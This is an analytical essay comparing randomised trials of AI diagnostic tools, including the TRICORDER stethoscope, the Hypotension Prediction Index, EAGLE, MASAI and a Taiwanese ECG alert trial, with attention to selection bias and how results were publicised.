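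According to Pillay in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, the controls were chosen by propensity score. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient would receive the examination, given recorded characteristics such as age and existing illnesses. Pairing people with similar scores makes the two groups similar, on average, in the characteristics used in the score.

Florian Klinglmueller pointed out in a comment on Lumley's post that the examined patients were older than other patients and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Heart failure is more common in such people, so without matching, even a useless device would seem to find more of it. Matching can correct for age if the records are accurate and the matches are close, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

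The most important of these is probably the doctor's reason for using the stethoscope. A doctor who decided to listen to a patient's heart, perhaps because she was breathless, might have ordered a blood test for heart failure anyway, whereas a control patient might have come in about a sore knee.

Suppose 3% of breathless patients and 0.5% of other patients receive a diagnosis of heart failure within a year, with or without the device. If half of the examined patients and a tenth of the matched controls are breathless, the diagnosis rates are 1.75% and 0.75%. The ratio is 2.33, the same as the published figure, even though the device had no effect. These numbers are invented, so the example shows only that a fairly ordinary amount of selection could have produced the real result.

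Randomisation doesn't protect against this. It made the two groups of practices similar; Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the average patient ages were 44.5 and 43.5 years. But doctors decided which patients within a practice to examine with the device. Matching is only an attempt to guess which patients the control doctors would have chosen if they had had it.

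### Whether low use explains the result

The investigators think the device worked but doctors didn't use it enough. Kelshiker told Medcalf that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and didn't connect well with electronic health records. By the end of the year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Pillay reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings.

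This explanation is supported by how few patients had an examination, at most 1.8% of those registered with the intervention practices. If those patients had only an average risk of heart failure, more than doubling their diagnoses would raise a practice's total by about 2%, which the trial could easily have missed.

However, average use exceeded the protocol's assumption of at least 60 examinations per practice per year. The average was 133, or about 92 without the five busiest practices. The protocol also listed fewer than five recordings per practice per month as a reason to intervene, and the monthly average over the year was 11.

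The examined patients also probably had a much higher risk than average, since they were older and doctors were meant to use the device mainly on people with symptoms. This matters because the randomised comparison limits how many extra cases the device can have found. At the top of the confidence interval, it would account for about 26 of the 1,342 diagnoses, or two for every 1,000 examinations. The per-protocol ratio implies more:

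| Risk of the examined patients | Extra diagnoses per 1,000 examinations if the true ratio is 2.33 |
|---|---|
| Same as the average patient | 2.5 |
| Five times the average | 12 |

In the second row, the intervention practices would have made about 12% more diagnoses overall, which is above the interval's upper limit of 2%. Low use can therefore explain why a helpful device made little difference across whole practices, but the overall result is hard to reconcile with the full 2.33 unless the examined patients were at little more than average risk. This calculation is rough, and the limit of two per 1,000 may be too strict because long waits for heart scans may have delayed some diagnoses until after the trial ended.

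Another possible explanation is that the trial counted every type of heart failure, but the algorithm is designed to detect only an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and many people with heart failure have a higher one. The device may also have been less accurate in ordinary practice than in earlier studies. Klinglmueller says the device's sensitivity was between 20% and 40% in the paper's secondary analyses, though he couldn't find how the investigators had established who was ill. The British Heart Foundation reports that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it.

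A better test of the device would be to record every patient with suspicious symptoms and show the doctor the result for a random half of them. Any difference in diagnoses would then come from seeing the result, not from the doctor's choice of patients. To test whether low use was the problem, investigators could randomise practices to the current device or to a version that enters its results in the health record automatically. If low use was the problem, both use and diagnoses should rise with the automatic version.

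The investigators could also use the existing data to compare everyone who consulted a doctor about breathlessness in the two groups of practices, whether or not they had the examination. Breathless patients attend both kinds of practice, so randomisation would still largely protect this comparison from bias. The comparison would also exclude most of the patients for whom the device was irrelevant. It would be biased only if having the device made doctors more likely to record breathlessness.

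### How the university, the manufacturer and a statistician described the trial

The public first heard about TRICORDER in August 2025, when the investigators presented it at a conference. The British Heart Foundation, which helped pay for the trial, announced that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure as similar patients who weren't. The charity didn't mention the intention-to-treat result. Lumley points out that the trial had already finished by then, so the story later changed because of the choice of analysis, not new data.

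Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial, did report the main result when the full paper came out in early 2026. Medcalf's article for the university states that the technology didn't significantly increase heart failure diagnoses. It presents inconsistent use as the main reason, although the trial didn't establish the cause. A second release, the Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, opens with the claim that the device detects heart conditions faster and more often, and gives the main result only later.

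*The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), a release from the manufacturer, Eko Health, omits the trial's main result, which was no improvement in detection at the population level. It gives the three per-protocol ratios and calls the trial one of the largest randomised evaluations of its kind, so a reader would naturally assume that the ratios came from the randomised comparison. In the release, the trial's senior investigator, Nicholas Peters, also says the findings confirm that doctors can use AI safely in routine care and improve "population-level outcomes" by doing so.

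Lumley reads the trial as evidence that giving doctors the device has no meaningful benefit, at least for detecting heart failure. He accepts that the per-protocol difference could be real, but says this depends on how similar the researchers made the two groups. He credits them and *The Lancet* with putting the randomised analysis first. His account is the most accurate of these because he distinguishes the randomised evidence from the unrandomised.

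### Trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index

Low use is less likely to explain the results of the Hypotension Prediction Index, the blood pressure alarm whose AUC is much disputed. The index runs continuously on a monitor in front of the anaesthetist, and in the largest trial it clearly changed what anaesthetists did.

That trial, reported in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), randomised patients having major abdominal operations at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In one group, anaesthetists followed a protocol for giving fluids or drugs when the index was above 80, and in the other they followed their usual practice. The main endpoint was a health outcome, moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days.

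| | Index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 459 | 458 |
| Received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Died within 30 days | 5 patients | 4 patients |

The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49. The trial therefore gives no good evidence of benefit, but it can't rule out a large one. It was designed to detect a halving of kidney injury, from 10% to 5%. If the index lowers the rate from 7.0% to 6.1%, a trial would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

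They didn't measure how much hypotension occurred or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so some anaesthetists may have ignored the index. But every hospital had previous experience with the system, and the extra drug treatment shows that many anaesthetists responded.

#### Less hypotension, no clear gain in health

*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis by several of the same researchers, combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients managed with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg (95% confidence interval 8 to 33 minutes). But neither kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, 0.64 to 1.13) nor complications (odds ratio 1.10, 0.83 to 1.46) changed significantly.

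These two sets of results come largely from different patients. The hypotension figures are from seven small trials with 617 patients. The health figures are from four trials with 1,310 patients, of whom 917 were in the 28-hospital trial, which didn't measure hypotension. The meta-analysis is therefore a weak independent check on that trial's kidney results. The hypotension findings are also rated at high risk of bias in the meta-analysis, because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and could have tried harder to keep their blood pressure up.

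*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial that measured both outcomes, in which Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group had less hypotension, but five of its 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with three of 71 in the other group. Eight cases are too few to show whether the index affects the kidneys.

Perhaps the index does reduce hypotension, but reducing hypotension does little for most patients. The Dutch PRETREAT trial tested whether reducing hypotension helps patients, without using the index. According to Critical Care Reviews, anaesthetists either aimed for higher blood pressures in patients at greater risk of hypotension or followed usual care. Among 3,247 patients, the higher targets cut exposure to hypotension, measured by depth and duration together, by 60%. Six months later, the average disability score was 17.7 out of 100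 with the higher targets and 18.2 with usual care. The investigators were looking for a five-point difference and stopped the trial early because they were very unlikely to find one.

If preventing hypotension doesn't help patients, predicting it perfectly won't either. The linked-evidence argument would then fail, because its first step is that treatment helps. PRETREAT doesn't settle whether prevention helps, because 29% of patients had no disability score at six months and few in either group had serious complications. In an earlier trial, INPRESS, high-risk patients had less organ damage when anaesthetists tailored blood pressure to each patient. The index could still help similar patients, but a trial would have to show that.

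### Screening for weak hearts around pregnancy in Nigeria

An AI stethoscope raised detection in Nigeria, where heart muscle disease around pregnancy is unusually common, although the same kind of device failed to do so in Britain. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised pregnant women and new mothers at six Nigerian hospitals to AI-guided screening or usual care. Screening identified a weak heart, meaning an ejection fraction below 50%, in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), compared with 12 of 608 (2.0%) under usual care (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27).

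*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* correctly describes this as a doubling of detection, but the estimate is based on 36 women and the true increase could be very small. The investigators also tried AI analysis of a standard electrocardiogram, which identified 20 women, a result not significantly different from usual care.

The trial's endpoint was detection. Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram, whatever the software reported, so a positive result could always be followed up. The investigators counted only the cases that the software had flagged. Women in the control group had an echocardiogram only if a doctor ordered one. The trial therefore compared AI screening plus a guaranteed scan with usual care, and an ordinary clinic with few scanners might find fewer cases.

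Klinglmueller, commenting on TRICORDER, points out that scanning patients chosen at random would also find some extra cases. The number of diagnoses therefore needs to be read alongside the number of false alarms. The software's high accuracy, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.98 for this condition, weakens this objection to the Nigerian trial.

### The EAGLE trial of AI electrocardiograms

Yao and colleagues (2021) reported the EAGLE trial in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomised 120 primary care teams in the United States, whose 22,641 patients had electrocardiograms during routine care. Software checked each electrocardiogram for signs of a low ejection fraction, and teams in the intervention group received the results.

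*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* also reports that doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction within 90 days in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the control group (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). That is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The two groups had a similar number of echocardiograms overall, so the software seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan rather than just prompting more scans.

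EAGLE also measured detection, not health outcomes. Many of the extra patients it detected presumably had few symptoms, and drugs that help people with established heart failure may help them less. Doctors who saw the AI result ordered an echocardiogram for only about half of the patients it flagged. An accuracy study would have counted every flagged patient who had the disease as a success.

EAGLE was better able to detect an effect than TRICORDER because of the patients it included. It counted only people who had an electrocardiogram, which doctors ordered in both groups, so the software could have affected almost everyone in the analysis. In TRICORDER, more than 98% of the people in the intervention group never had the test being studied. Both trials kept the randomised groups intact, but EAGLE's effect would have been much harder to see if it had counted everyone registered with the same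 doctors.

### Mammograms in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-assisted breast cancer screening on almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

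Gommers and colleagues published the main result in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening appointments. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

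| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it raised the rate by less than 20%. It met that standard, but they didn't show that it lowered the rate.

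An interval cancer is closer to a health outcome than a cancer found at screening, because a woman typically notices it as a lump or another symptom. But the trial has not shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Finding out would take much longer and probably require more participants.

The two rows of cancer counts show that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next appointment, there should have been about 76 fewer. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared later or not at all. Finding some of them two years earlier may save lives, while others may be overdiagnosis. Later rounds of screening should help to separate the two, because cancers found early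 by AI should be missing from the next round.

This uncertainty may not matter much to a screening programme short of radiologists. The programme can nearly halve the number of readings without a clear increase in interval cancers, which is a benefit even if the software doesn't help any woman live longer.

### Deaths in a Taiwanese trial

The strongest evidence that a diagnostic AI can improve health comes from a trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients (Lin et al., 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). Software analysed the patients' electrocardiograms and estimated their risk of dying. In the intervention group, physicians received a report and a warning message about anyone at high risk.

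Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the interval only just excludes it.

The reduction was concentrated among patients whose electrocardiograms the software classified as high-risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Physicians received warnings only about these patients, which supports the idea that the warnings were responsible. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care. However, cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, an implausibly large effect based on very few deaths.

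Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the warnings saved lives. The software predicted death rather than identifying a disease with a known treatment, so it would have been hard to make a linked-evidence case for it in advance. An accuracy study could have shown that it predicted death well, but not that physicians could prevent it. The result needs repeating in other hospitals, especially ones where seriously ill patients already receive closer attention.

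### What separates the successes from the failures

The trials differ in their endpoints as well as their results:

| Trial | Main endpoint | Detection or health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRICORDER | New heart failure diagnoses | Detection | No increase |
| Index in 28 hospitals | Kidney injury | Health | No clear reduction |
| Nigeria | Weak hearts found | Detection | 4.1% against 2.0% |
| EAGLE | Low ejection fraction diagnosed | Detection | 2.1% against 1.6% |
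| MASAI | Interval cancers | Between the two | No worse, with fewer readings |
| Taiwan | Deaths within 90 days | Health | 3.6% against 4.3% |

Some of the apparent successes were judged by an easier standard. Nobody yet knows whether the extra patients diagnosed in EAGLE or in Nigeria lived longer or felt better. The trials of the index would also count as successes if they had measured only hypotension. TRICORDER's failure is more surprising than theirs, because it didn't even increase the number of diagnoses.

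The trials differ most obviously in how much extra work the device required. In EAGLE, MASAI and the Taiwanese trial, the software analysed a test the patient was having anyway, and the result reached the doctor automatically. In TRICORDER, doctors had to remember to use the device, connect it to a phone, make a clean recording and enter the result by hand. Pillay regards this as the main lesson of the comparison with EAGLE. The inference is reasonable and agrees with the reasons TRICORDER doctors gave for why they stopped using the device.

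However, fitting into the routine is not always necessary or sufficient. The Nigerian trial, which guaranteed a scan for every woman screened, found more disease even though it used a handheld device. The index needs almost no extra effort once the monitor is running, and anaesthetists acted on it, but their patients were not clearly healthier. What happens after the result may matter as much as how easily the doctor gets it.

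Any of these patterns could be a coincidence, because the six trials tested different software on different diseases in different health systems. EAGLE and TRICORDER are the most comparable, since both used software to look for a low ejection fraction in primary care, but they differed in the patients they counted, the diagnoses they included and the signal the software analysed. No trial has yet randomised doctors to the same algorithm with and without automatic delivery of its results.
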